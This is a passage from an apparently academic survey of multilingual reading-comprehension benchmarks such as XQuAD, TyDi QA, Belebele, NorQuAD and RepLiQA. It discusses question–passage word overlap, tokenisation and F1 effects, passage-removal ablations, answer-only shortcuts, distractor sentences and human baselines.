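NorQuAD's question writers can see the passage and are told to reword it in their questions. Other span-extraction tests use different methods, mostly to cover more languages.

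XQuAD is the simplest of these tests. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, had professional translators put 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from SQuAD into ten languages. The dataset is therefore fully parallel, and it keeps whatever overlap the English questions had with their paragraphs.

MLQA is also parallel, but it takes its passages from existing Wikipedia articles instead of translating them for the test. Lewis and colleagues searched Wikipedia in seven languages for sentences with the same meaning and kept the paragraphs around them. Crowd workers wrote English questions with answers inside the shared sentence. Translators then put each question into the other languages and marked the answer in the existing passage. The researchers discarded questions that shared more than half their wording with the shared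 sentence. Some of the passages are still translations, because volunteers often translate Wikipedia articles from English. Some questions also had no answer in the other language because the matched sentences differed slightly. The researchers removed these, which made up 6.6% of the Vietnamese cases and 21.9% of the German ones.

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, addressed the cause of the overlap by having people write questions without reading the answer, so they could not borrow its words. Each writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they wanted to know that the snippet did not answer. A snippet that begins "Apple is a fruit" might lead to a question about the disease that killed Steve Jobs. A Google search then found an article, and annotators marked the answer if there was one. People wrote the questions in each of the test's 11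 languages, without translation.

Clark and colleagues counted how many words a question shares with the 200 characters around its answer, leaving out the 100 most common words. For TyDi QA they used a simplified version in which the model gets only the passage that contains the answer, as in SQuAD.

| Test | English | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| MLQA | 0.91 | 0.61 | not included |
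| TyDi QA | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

An English XQuAD question shares four times as many words with the text around its answer as a TyDi QA question does. Scores are also lower on TyDi QA. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, mBERT had an English F1 of 83.0 on SQuAD with one reference answer, 77.7 on MLQA and 73.4 on TyDi QA. Lower overlap does not explain all of the drop, because the three tests differ in other ways too. For example, MLQA's passages are longer than SQuAD's.

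The drawback of the TyDi QA method is that the questions differ between languages. Clark and colleagues warn against comparing scores between languages, because topics, annotators and the quality of Wikipedia all vary. XQuAD and MLQA allow the comparison, but translation may change the difficulty. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found one way this happens. When two related texts are translated separately, the words are chosen independently, and some of the overlap between the texts disappears. They studied pairs of sentences, but MLQA questions and passages are also worded separately in every language except English.

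MultiWikiQA, by Smart, uses a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, instead of human writers. The model read a Wikipedia article and wrote two to ten questions, with answers that had to occur in the article word for word. The same model then reworded each question without seeing the article. This produced about 1.2 million items in 306 languages. The rewording step resembles NorQuAD's rules, but without the article the model cannot check which words to avoid, and Smart reports no overlap figures. In a survey, 156 people rated the fluency of questions in 30 of the languages, and the average for each language was above "mostly natural". They were told to ignore whether a question could be answered, so the ratings don't show whether the stored answers are right.

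### Why word structure gets in the way

A span is a sequence of words, and languages differ in what they put into a word. This affects scoring as well as how hard the span is to find.

In a Finnish example from Clark and colleagues, a question asks who invented the days of the week ("viikonpäivät"), and the passage mentions a seven-day week ("seitsenpäiväinen viikko"). The English translations share the word "week", but the Finnish texts have no whole word in common. In a Russian example, both texts name Uranus and the Earth, but the names have different endings because they play different grammatical roles. Simple word matching therefore fails more often in Finnish and Russian than in English, even when the question writer makes no effort to avoid the passage's wording. The low overlap of the Russian questions in the table above comes partly from grammar, so it doesn't show that they were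 worded more carefully.

The same mistake can lower F1 by different amounts in different languages. If the reference answer is "as head of state" and the reply leaves out "as", the reply contains three of the four words and its F1 is 0.86. In Norwegian, the reference is "som statsoverhode" and the reply is "statsoverhode", which contains one of the two words, so its F1 is 0.67. The Norwegian score is lower because Norwegian writes "head of state" as a single word.

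Word endings also cause problems when models write their answers freely. An encoder that selects a span returns the word as it appears in the passage, but a chat model may give the dictionary form, as in the earlier example of "Unkari" for "Unkarissa", and score zero. Requiring answers to be whole words from the passage is fair to encoders but penalizes chat models, more so in Finnish than in English.

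Some scripts have no spaces between words. Clark and colleagues dropped Thai and Japanese from their simplified task because existing tools could not process them. Lewis and colleagues wrote a separate rule for splitting Chinese text, and ignored articles such as "the" only in the four languages that have them as separate words. These choices are sensible, but each makes an F1 of 60 mean something slightly different from one language to the next.

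MultiWikiQA makes the problem visible, because it covers so many languages. The table shows the F1 of a prompted model, the base version of Mistral Small 3.1, and of XLM-RoBERTa, which Smart fine-tuned on about a thousand examples per language:

| Language | Mistral Small 3.1 | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 90.3 | 49.4 |
| English | 79.5 | 28.1 |
| Norwegian (Bokmål) | 77.1 | 31.6 |
| Thai | 63.7 | 24.6 |
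| Japanese | 50.0 | 14.9 |
| Khmer | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| Tibetan | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Neither model is likely to read Welsh better than English. The Welsh articles are probably shorter or more uniform, which makes the answers easier to locate. XLM-RoBERTa scored 31.6 in Norwegian here, while a model of the same family scored 78.4 on NorQuAD, which is also in Norwegian. The passages here are whole articles, and the training set is about a quarter of the size of NorQuAD's.

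The low scores are harder to interpret. If the scoring script splits text at spaces, a whole phrase in Thai, Japanese, Khmer or Tibetan counts as one word, and a reply that is slightly too long earns zero. But this would affect Thai as much as Khmer, and the Thai score is eight times as high. XLM-RoBERTa does almost as well in Khmer as in English, which suggests that the Khmer items are answerable and that Mistral's 7.7 reflects its weak Khmer. In Tibetan, none of Smart's six models scored above 4%, and the scores alone don't show whether the problem was the models, the questions or the scoring.

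## Experiments that remove or change part of the input

Belebele's rule is that nobody should be able to answer its questions without the passage. The most direct way to check this is an input ablation, which means removing the passages and running the test again. A model that still scores above chance must be using something else, such as facts it learned in training or hints in the answer options.

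A model that scores high without the passage can answer the questions some other way, but it may still use the passage when it has it, just as a person who knows where Napoleon was born may still read the paragraph about his birth. A chance-level score without the passage doesn't prove that the questions require it, because another model may find cues that this one missed.

Researchers test models without the passage in two ways. They can train a model on items without passages, which measures how well it can learn to predict the answer from the question and options alone. Or they can take a trained model and leave out the passage only at test time, which measures what that particular model already knows or can guess. Most studies up to 2022 trained their models, and most later ones prompt them.

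### Ablations before large language models

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on five English datasets with either the passages or the questions scrambled. Four of their results, in percent correct:

| Test | Whole item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (missing names) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
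| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (exact match) | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

The Children's Book Test consists of 20 sentences from a children's book and a 21st with a word missing, which the solver chooses from ten candidates. A model that saw only the 21st sentence found half of the missing names. On missing verbs, another model did slightly better without the 20 sentences (55.7%) than with them (52.5%). In a third experiment, a model given only the last of the 20 sentences scored 22.8% on names, compared with 22.6% for the whole passage. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) calls it partial comprehension when a small part of the text is enough to find the answer.

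The CNN dataset replaces all names with neutral labels so that a model cannot use what it has learned about a person. Who-did-What keeps the real names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspected that their models had memorised facts about the people in it. This may be why models lost more than half of their score on CNN in the ablation but kept most of it on Who-did-What.

SQuAD did best. Deleting the passage from a span-extraction item would also delete the answer, so the researchers built fake passages that contained the answers to several questions in random order, padded with random words. Given only the question and a fake passage, a model almost never picked the right answer. This is also encouraging for NorQuAD, which follows SQuAD's design. But the model was trained only on SQuAD's own training questions, whereas a current chat model has been trained on most of Wikipedia and can answer "Corsica"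 without any passage.

### Questions that general knowledge can answer

Multiple choice makes guessing easier. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained the ELECTRA model twice, once on complete items and once on items without the passages. On RACE++, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese students, the version trained without passages scored 57% and the version trained on complete items scored 85%. In their example, "Mina's sister's name is", with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David, a solver who has not read the passage can rule out David.

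To find such questions automatically, they computed an effective number of options from the probabilities that the passage-free model assigned to the four answers:

effective number of options = 2^H, where H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If the model gives every option 25%, H is 2 and the effective number of options is 4, which means the model is completely uncertain. If it gives David 0% and splits the probability equally among the other three, the effective number is 3. If it gives one option 90% and divides the rest equally, the number is about 1.5.

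The measure also picked out questions that people can guess. Three graduate students answered 200 questions without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions where the model was most certain and 32% on the 100 where it was least certain, not far above chance. That is a small group of highly educated readers, but it suggests that a good part of the model's success came from the kind of knowledge an exam candidate also has. (On the 50 questions where the passage helped the model most, it raised the students' scores by about 70 points.)

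A model could also have learned the habits of one set of question writers. Liusie and colleagues checked this by testing the passage-free models on other datasets. The one trained on RACE++ still scored 54% on CosmosQA, a test of common sense about everyday stories, so it had learned something more general than the style of RACE++. The same model scored only 35% on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning.

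*Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022) was designed to prevent models from answering from only part of the input. Each item has a four-sentence story and four possible endings, and up to four questions share the same endings, so the right ending depends on the question. A model trained on the endings alone scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but a model trained on the questions and endings without the stories scored 86%. In one story, Cindy puts up a fence to keep groundhogs away from her vegetables, and a question asks for the most positive outcome for her crops. The answer is the ending in which no groundhog gets in and the harvest is good, which anyone can pick out as the happiest without reading the story. One question writer told the researchers that it was practically impossible to write a question that nobody could answer without the story, unless the readers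 were small children.

### Correcting a score for what survives

An ablation gives two scores for the same test, and a simple correction combines them. Suppose that a model scores 85% with the passages and 45% without them (both numbers are made up). Out of 100 questions, it can answer 45 without reading, so the passage can make a difference only on the other 55. With the passages it gets 85 right. If these include all of the earlier 45, the remaining 40 must come from the 55:

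share solved by reading = (score with passage − score without) ÷ (1 − score without)

(0.85 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45) = 0.73

The model solved 73% of the questions that it could not answer without the passage. On a test with 900 questions, like Belebele, this figure would have a sampling error of about ±4 percentage points.

A passage can mislead a model or contradict what it learned in training, so adding the passage can turn right answers into wrong ones. The correction assumes this never happens. If the model in the example lost 5 of its 45 right answers this way, it must have answered 45 of the other 55 questions correctly, or 82%. The 73% is therefore a lower limit on the share of the remaining questions it got right. But some of those right answers may be luck, since a model that has to guess may guess differently when it sees more text. The formula also leaves out the first 45 questions,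 which the model may also have answered by reading the passage.

Applied to the two studies from 2022, the formula gives:

| Test | Study | With passage | Without | Share of remaining questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Ashida and Sugawara | 87.9 | 60.1 | 70% |
| RACE++ | Liusie and colleagues | 85.0 | 57.3 | 65% |
| QuAIL | Ashida and Sugawara | 81.7 | 51.8 | 62% |
| CosmosQA | Ashida and Sugawara | 87.8 | 72.5 | 56% |
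| CosmosQA | Liusie and colleagues | 84.5 | 68.5 | 51% |
| ReClor | Liusie and colleagues | 69.8 | 51.8 | 37% |
| Possible Stories | Ashida and Sugawara | 88.5 | 86.4 | 15% |

RACE and CosmosQA have nearly the same uncorrected scores, around 88 in Ashida and Sugawara's runs, but the correction separates them by 14 points. These shares are rough because both studies trained separate models for the two conditions. The model trained without passages may have learned tricks that the other didn't need, so the assumption is less safe than with a single prompted model.

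### The answer options alone

Some experiments remove the question as well, leaving only the answer options. By 2022, Ashida and Sugawara had trained a model this way, and it scored 47% on RACE and 57% on CosmosQA. *Artifacts or Abduction* showed in 2024 that prompted models can also choose answers from the options alone after seeing only 5 to 25 solved examples. These models beat the majority baseline, which always picks the most frequent answer, in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the right answers.

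The same study tested three explanations for the success:

- The models might have memorised the test. The researchers kept the question but put the correct answer in all four positions, or left all four empty. Only a model that remembered the letter could then answer. The models beat the baseline just once, and barely.
- The models might favour certain options in themselves, such as famous names. The researchers showed each option separately and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, two tests of school and college knowledge, this worked less well than showing all four options together, so the models must have been comparing them.
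- The models might be working out the missing question. When the researchers asked for a question that would fit the options and then for its answer, the models did about as well as with the plain options. Among 43 successful cases that the researchers read, the invented question had the same meaning as the real one in 42%.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models that could reason at length before answering. All scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the question was included, but in only 15 when it was removed.

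Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the reasoning texts that the models wrote on ARC. Some relied on crude cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, or guessed the missing question. The guessed question matched the real one in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered incorrectly. Because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, the researchers ran several checks and treat the texts as soft evidence. In one check, GPT-5 could tell from the text which option the model had picked in over 90% of cases.

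*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* removed both the passage and the question from five multiple-choice reading tests, leaving only the answer options. Commercial models given no solved examples consistently scored above the majority baseline. Asking them to eliminate options one by one, or to imagine a passage that would make an option correct, gave similar accuracy. The study concludes that the models' success reflects real reasoning and not artefacts alone. That may be right, but similar accuracy is only indirect evidence that the models were already reasoning in these ways, because two methods can have the same accuracy and succeed on different questions.

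### Artefact or inference

One way to read such results is that the items are faulty. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question that asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model that saw only the options chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. The kitchen clue was an annotation artefact, and the better set of options removed it.

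On the other interpretation, the model has used a clever and legitimate strategy, narrowing down the answers as a student might in an exam. This is a reasonable defence of a knowledge test, because someone who can rule out false statements about spiders and rabbits has some of the knowledge being tested. It is a much weaker defence of a reading test, because the score is supposed to reflect reading the passage, and the model has not read it.

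In a multilingual test, a model has to understand the options before it can reason about them. A model that scores 40% on Khmer questions without the passages has understood some Khmer, although only short phrases, and would presumably score higher on the same questions in English. Anyone correcting scores for guessing should therefore run the ablation separately in every language instead of subtracting the English figure everywhere.

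Options also help a model that has the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* measured this by asking the same questions with and without options, mostly in tests of mathematics and knowledge. With k options, the extra accuracy is

extra = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − accuracy without options × (k − 1)/k

A model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four options, because it should guess a quarter of the other 40% correctly. If it actually scores 80%, the formula gives 0.10, so 10 points come from using the options in some way other than random guessing. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options gained significantly. When models had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for performance without options.

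The researchers then replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In questions with four options, this was the right answer a quarter of the time. The change reduced the gain, because a model could no longer rely on one of the listed answers being right.

### No published ablation of Belebele

No one seems to have published results on Belebele with the passages removed, and the word-overlap checks by Bandarkar and colleagues are no substitute. Scores on the other reading tests in the table above fell by between 2 and 30 points without the passages, but placing Belebele anywhere in that range would be a guess.

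Testing a model on Belebele without the passages would take 900 short prompts per language, and a researcher who already has the normal scores would only need to delete the passage from each prompt. Until someone publishes the result, a model that scores 85% on Belebele may have understood 85% of the passages or considerably fewer.

### Easy and hard questions

Ablations can also remove a smaller part of an item. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) tests two simple strategies on 12 English datasets. The first uses only the opening words of the question. In the paper's SQuAD example, the question asks when hackers got into the e-mail system of Sony Pictures, and the passage contains a single date, so the word "when" is enough to find the answer. The second looks for the answer in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

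On SQuAD, a model called BiDAF had a token F1 of 77.2 with complete questions, 44.6 with only the first four words, and 14.9 with only the first word. With two words, it found at least half of the answer to 22% of the questions. For 76% of the questions, the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer. BiDAF had an F1 of 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others.

After setting aside the questions that either strategy could handle, the researchers were left with a hard subset of 16% of SQuAD, on which the model's F1 was 45.2. The method itself causes some of the drop from the full-set score, because removing the questions a model answers correctly from two words also removes many that it would have answered correctly anyway. The effect is clearest on MCTest, where the score on the hard subset was 4%, far below the 25% that random guessing would get if its correct guesses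 had not been removed. The share of easy questions is therefore better evidence than the score on the hard ones.

The strategies should work less well on NorQuAD. SQuAD's passages average about 150 words, while NorQuAD's have at least 300, so they will more often contain several dates that could answer a "when" question. But half of NorQuAD's questions start with a word that, like "when", narrows the search.

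### Added sentences

Researchers can also add text that should not change the answer. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence into SQuAD passages that resembled the question but didn't answer it. In the ferry example from the first section, the question is how passengers got from Vik to Solnes in April, and the added sentence could be "In April, a helicopter took passengers from Voss to Sandnes." A careful reader sees that the places are different, but a program that looks for "April", "passengers", "from" and "to" will answer "a helicopter".

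Sugawara and colleagues ran BiDAF on Jia and Liang's altered version of SQuAD, and its F1 fell to 50.4, from 77.2 on the original. When they gave the model only the sentence most similar to the question, its F1 rose from 58.2 to 81.1 on the questions whose answer was in that sentence. The model could extract the answer from the right sentence, so the rest of the passage must have been causing errors.

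Adding an irrelevant sentence comes closer than an ablation to showing how a model behaves in the normal test, because the model still has the whole item. If it had understood the passage, the extra sentence would do little harm. A milder explanation of the result is that word matching was a sensible thing to learn, since the sentence that looks like the question usually does contain the answer in ordinary SQuAD passages. Ho and colleagues report in their survey that other researchers later put distracting sentences in various positions and found that models were fragile but could be made more robust.

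The survey describes several other changes, and models did badly on most of them:

- Replacing words in the question with synonyms lowered scores.
- A short fixed text, added to the passage, made a model give the same answer to 72% of SQuAD's "why" questions.
- Small edits that changed the correct answer caused large drops, because the models didn't change their answers to match.
- Given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question of who is not an actor, a model chose Mark.

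The models in these studies are several generations old, and a current model may not confuse Aaron and Mark. Newer models still have trouble with longer inputs, however. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on inputs with several passages, only some of which contained the answer. Irrelevant passages in any language made the answers worse, and those in the language of the question had a slightly larger effect.

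### Shuffled words

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2019), Si, Wang and colleagues trained BERT on five reading tests, including RACE and MCTest, after shuffling the words in the passages or removing some words. BERT did unexpectedly well, and the researchers concluded that it doesn't need correct syntax to solve these tasks.

A shuffled passage still contains a lot of information. If the words of Belebele's insect passage were shuffled, "hide", "places", "wings" and "fold" would still be there, and "hiding spaces" would still be the best guess. The experiment shows that the tests rarely depend on who did what to whom. It doesn't show that a model trained on normal text ignores word order, because the model in the experiment was trained on shuffled text.

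Si and colleagues therefore also attacked a normally trained BERT by inserting keywords that made no readable sense but were likely to confuse the model. Its scores dropped significantly, although a reader who followed the sentences would have ignored these keywords. Together, the two results make it likely that BERT relied mostly on keywords in these tests.

### Passage and question in different languages

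Changing the language of only one part of an item can separate the ability to read the passage from the ability to write the answer, which a normal score combines. Qi and colleagues did this with XQuAD, the parallel version of SQuAD, which now covers 12 languages. They asked each question in one language and supplied the passage in the same language or in one of the other 11. They tested small and medium-sized models from 2024 (Aya Expanse, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5), with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A reply counted as correct if it contained the whole reference answer.

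The models did much better with a passage in any language than with no passage. Even Aya Expanse, which doesn't officially support Thai, always did better with a Thai passage than with none. The models did best when the passage was in the language of the question. When it was in another language, they often found the right answer but gave it in the language of the passage, although the prompt specified which language to use.

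The language of the question predicted the score much better than the language of the passage did. Qi and colleagues infer that the models understood foreign passages fairly well and that their main difficulty was writing the answer in the right language. Alternatively, the scoring may have been too strict, since the researchers found that many of the answers marked wrong were synonyms, slight rewordings, or names spelled differently in another script. Either way, a low span-extraction score in a language may come from how the answer was written or scored. A multiple-choice test such as Belebele avoids this problem because the model replies with a letter.

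Belebele would suit mixed-language experiments well. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that, because it is parallel, a researcher can give the passage in one language and the question and options in another. FLORES has passages in 83 more languages, and a model could read those and answer English questions about them. This design would also simplify the correction for guessing. If the question and options are always in English, the score without a passage is the same for every passage language, so any difference between languages has to come from reading the passages.

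In a related experiment, Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated whole items (passages, questions and options) from 91 languages into English and gave them to the largest version of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chat model from 2023. Its average accuracy rose from 44.1% in the original languages to 57.1% on the translations. Translation helped in 68 of the languages, and the model did clearly better without it only in German and Italian. The model scored 78.8% on Belebele's own English items.

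The model and the questions were the same, apart from errors made by the translation program. At least 13 of the roughly 35 points that separate the other languages from English must therefore come from the model's trouble with those languages, not from the difficulty of the questions. This is good evidence that a low Belebele score reflects weak command of a language, at least for a model trained mostly on English. The rest of the gap could come from translation errors, faults in the items, or both.

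### Invented documents

A test can stop a model from answering from memory by asking about invented events, which the model can learn about only from the text. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had writers in India create 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, with fictitious people, places and events, on topics such as local politics, folklore and company policies. One article describes a ransomware attack on Greenfield University on October 15, 2023, and a question asks about the incident on that date.

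For RepLiQA, other workers wrote five questions per document. They saw only an automatic summary, so about a fifth of the 89,770 questions have no answer in the document. Unlike NorQuAD, RepLiQA can therefore measure whether a model replies that a text doesn't answer a question. The models tested often made up an answer instead, even though the prompt told them to reply that there was none.

Monteiro and colleagues compared models' performance on RepLiQA and TriviaQA, whose passages come from Wikipedia. They scored answers by recall alone, which doesn't penalize extra words. Most models did clearly worse on RepLiQA, and the recall of Cohere's Command R+ was half as high there. The gap was small for three models, including Claude 3 Sonnet.

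TriviaQA and RepLiQA differ in the kinds of documents and questions they use, as well as in familiarity. A second experiment avoids this problem by removing the document and keeping the test the same. Without the document, recall on TriviaQA hardly fell, and the GPT models improved slightly, perhaps because the passages had distracted them. Recall on RepLiQA was poor, as it should be. A model's TriviaQA score is therefore very little evidence of whether it read the document.

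Larger models also did better on TriviaQA with or without the passages, but size made no consistent difference on RepLiQA, where GPT-3.5 beat the larger GPT-4o. Part of what looks like better reading in larger models may therefore be better memory. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

RepLiQA is in English, so it can't replace a parallel dataset, though translators could translate invented passages as they did the FLORES passages. Invented facts also stop being new once they are online. The researchers released the dataset in five parts, the last scheduled for June 2025, to delay its appearance in training data, but models may have been trained on it by now.

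Invented documents don't prevent word matching. The date in the Greenfield question also appears in the article, so matching the date is enough to find the right sentence.

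## How well people do on the same questions

A human baseline is needed to show what score good reading would earn, since removing the passage shows only how much of a score can be earned without reading it. Good readers rarely score 100%, because people make mistakes and some reference answers are wrong or debatable. The baselines for Belebele and NorQuAD come from 18 people in total, all of whom work or study in language technology.

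### Belebele in English

Four of Belebele's authors each drew about 30 English questions at random and answered them in a blind test. They averaged 97.6%, or about three wrong answers between them. Bandarkar and colleagues give a 95% interval of 93.1% to 99.5% for accuracy on all 900 questions. No model in their paper reached that range, and the best, the largest Llama 2, scored 90.9% in English.

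The interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of people. These four had helped design the test, so they knew to watch for its many tempting wrong answers. They may also have seen some of the questions during the manual checks. Ordinary readers with less reason to concentrate would probably score lower.

Bandarkar and colleagues also write that people fluent in the target language can answer all the questions if they read attentively. Their test supports this for English, but for the other 121 variants it is an assumption about the translations.

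### Belebele in Norwegian

The only published human baseline for Belebele outside English seems to be in *NorEval*. Twelve volunteers, all native speakers with higher degrees and a background in language technology, answered 50 randomly chosen questions in Bokmål. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The table compares the human scores in *NorEval* with the best score of any model it tested, all in Bokmål. The models were open, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and far weaker than today's best models.

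| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 90.0 | 80.2 |
| NorQuAD (token F1) | 91.1 | 76.7 |
| NorOpenBookQA (elementary science) | 100.0 | 87.4 |
| NorCommonsenseQA (common sense) | 90.0 | 72.2 |
| NorTruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 83.3 | 74.6 |
| NCB (placing commas) | 88.0 | 90.0 |

On Belebele, the people answered 45 of 50 questions correctly and led by about 10 points. The margin of error on that difference is nearly 9 points, so the lead is only just larger than chance could produce.

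Majority voting also makes the people look better than any one of them was. Three readers who each get 80% right, and who make their mistakes independently, reach 90% by majority. The agreement figure in *NorEval* makes it possible to estimate how the individual volunteers did. Their votes matched the majority 86.7% of the time, which is 130 of 150 votes and leaves 20 dissenting ones. If at least two of the three agreed on every question, there are two extreme cases:

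- All 20 dissenting votes fell on the 45 questions that the majority got right. Those votes were then wrong, and 115 of 150 votes were correct (77%).
- Five of them fell on the five questions that the majority got wrong, one on each, and all five were correct. The other 15 were wrong, which makes 125 correct votes (83%).

The average volunteer therefore scored between 77% and 83%, though the figure could be as high as 87% if the three sometimes gave three different answers. The best model scored 80.2%, about the same as the average volunteer and 10 points below a panel of three. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because *NorEval* reports each model's best score over several wordings of the prompt.

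Educated native speakers individually scored around 80% in Norwegian, which is oddly low given that four authors averaged 97.6% in English. The volunteers may have taken less care, the 50 questions may have been unusually hard, or the Norwegian versions may contain faults. If the volunteers were careless, a model that scores 85% in Norwegian still has a lot of room to improve, but if the questions are faulty, it may be close to the highest score it can get by reading. Someone could start to find out in an hour by reading the five questions that the majority got wrong.

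### How often two readers of NorQuAD agree

The two students who wrote NorQuAD also supplied its human baseline. In a separate stage, each answered questions that the other had written, 1,378 in all, chosen at random. Their exact match was 79.1% and their token F1 91.8. Ivanova and colleagues break the scores down by question word:

| Question word | Questions | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
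| når (when) | 221 | 87.3% | 94.6 |
| hvorfor (why) | 93 | 87.1% | 94.9 |
| hvor (where, how many) | 284 | 84.5% | 94.8 |
| hvordan (how) | 150 | 82.7% | 90.4 |
| hvem (who) | 188 | 79.3% | 91.3 |
| hva (what) | 259 | 69.9% | 88.6 |
| hvilke (which) | 183 | 66.7% | 88.8 |

Exact match measures whether two people chose exactly the same words as the answer, not how hard the question is. "Why" questions score higher than "who" questions in this table, possibly because it is clearer where a reason starts and ends in a text than where a person's name and title do. On "which" questions the students disagreed a third of the time but still had an F1 of 88.8, so most of those disagreements must have been small.

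Ivanova and colleagues sort the disagreements into three kinds: how long the span should be, which part of the passage answers the question, and whether to include function words such as "as" or "in". The table gives two examples of the second kind and one of each of the others, with the F1 that one answer would get if the other were the reference.

| Disagreement | Question | The two answers | F1 | Who was wrong? |
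|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span length | What is a *runebomme* (a drum) made from? | An animal skin, mainly reindeer; or the same skin plus the wooden frame under it | 0.48 | Nobody |
| Different span, vague question | Where was Napoleon born? | "in Corsica" from one sentence; "Corsica" from another | 0.67 | The question writer, slightly |
| Different span, misreading | In what city is Nidarosdomen (a cathedral)? | "Trondheim"; "Trøndelag", which is a region | 0 | The reader |
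| Function word | What did Miklós Horthy work as until 1944? | With or without "som" (as) | 0.86 | Nobody |

Only the cathedral answer is a reading mistake, but all four pairs fail exact match. The paper doesn't report how common each kind of mismatch was.

On the questions where the students' answers differed, their average F1 must have been about 61 out of 100 for the overall score to be 91.8. The same calculation for the Norwegian model NB-BERT gives 38 on the test set. These rough figures suggest that when the students disagreed, they usually chose nearly the same words, while the model more often chose a different part of the passage.

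These disagreements limit how high anyone can score through reading comprehension alone. A third fluent Norwegian would presumably also match the stored answer about four times in five, and perhaps less often, because the two students knew the rules for marking answers and a newcomer wouldn't. Careful reading doesn't reveal whether a particular student would have included the drum's frame, though a fine-tuned model may learn this from the training questions. A model that reached 90% exact match on NorQuAD would have learned the two Oslo students' marking habits very well, and the last ten points would be little evidence of how well it understands Norwegian.

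The cap also affects models that read well. One question in *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR* (2021) asks what Deng Xiaoping proposed in the 1980s. The reference answer is "that there should be only one China", and the model answered "the reunification of China". The paper treats both as equally valid and reports that, in a manual check of mismatches, the model's answers were often as good as the reference answers or better.

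### Questions written later

NB-BERT was not alone in doing better on the later Wikipedia questions. These are the F1 scores on the test questions, in order of writing:

| Test questions | Students | NB-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, earlier half | 85.0 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia, later half | 91.8 | 80.4 |
| News, earlier half | 92.8 | 80.1 |
| News, later half | 94.4 | 80.4 |

(Exact match is less useful here. The two Wikipedia halves average 68.8% for the students, but the paper gives 72.7% for the same questions taken together.)

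The students' scores rise at every step, and most of the rise comes at the first. The model's scores rise once and then stay flat. The students answered in a separate stage, and a model's Norwegian doesn't improve from one test question to the next, so the higher scores probably come from the questions. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the annotators became more consistent over time. The earliest passages may also have been harder by chance.

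About a quarter of the test questions are probably vaguer than the rest, so a wrong answer to one of them is weaker evidence that the reader misunderstood. NB-BERT's shortfall on these questions was larger than the 10 F1 points by which it trailed the students on the whole test, though part of that shortfall may be due to chance.

### Baselines in other languages

Several span-extraction tests in the style of SQuAD have human scores:

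- *SQuAD* (2016) collected at least three answers to each English test question, treated the second as the human reply and compared it with the others. A reply counted as correct if it matched any of them. The result was 77.0% exact match and 86.8 F1. Most mismatches concerned inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".
- *FQuAD* (2020), a French test, reports a human F1 equal to SQuAD's and an exact match 6 points lower. Exact match fell quickly as answers got longer, which may explain part of that gap.
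- *KorQuAD1.0* (2019), a Korean test, reports 80.2% exact match and 91.2 F1. It counts shared characters instead of shared words, because Korean attaches grammatical endings to its words.

*FQuAD* takes its English figures from a later version of the test, SQuAD 1.1, and reports a human score of 82.3% exact match and 91.2 F1. The human exact-match baseline on what most people call SQuAD is therefore either 77.0% or 82.3%. A model that scores 80% would be above or below the human baseline depending on which figure is used.

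The choice of metric can matter as much. On *KorQuAD1.0*, a fine-tuned BERT scored 1.4 points below people on F1 (89.8) but 8.5 points below them on exact match (71.7%). Judged by F1 alone, the model seems to read almost as well as people, although both scores are for the same answers.

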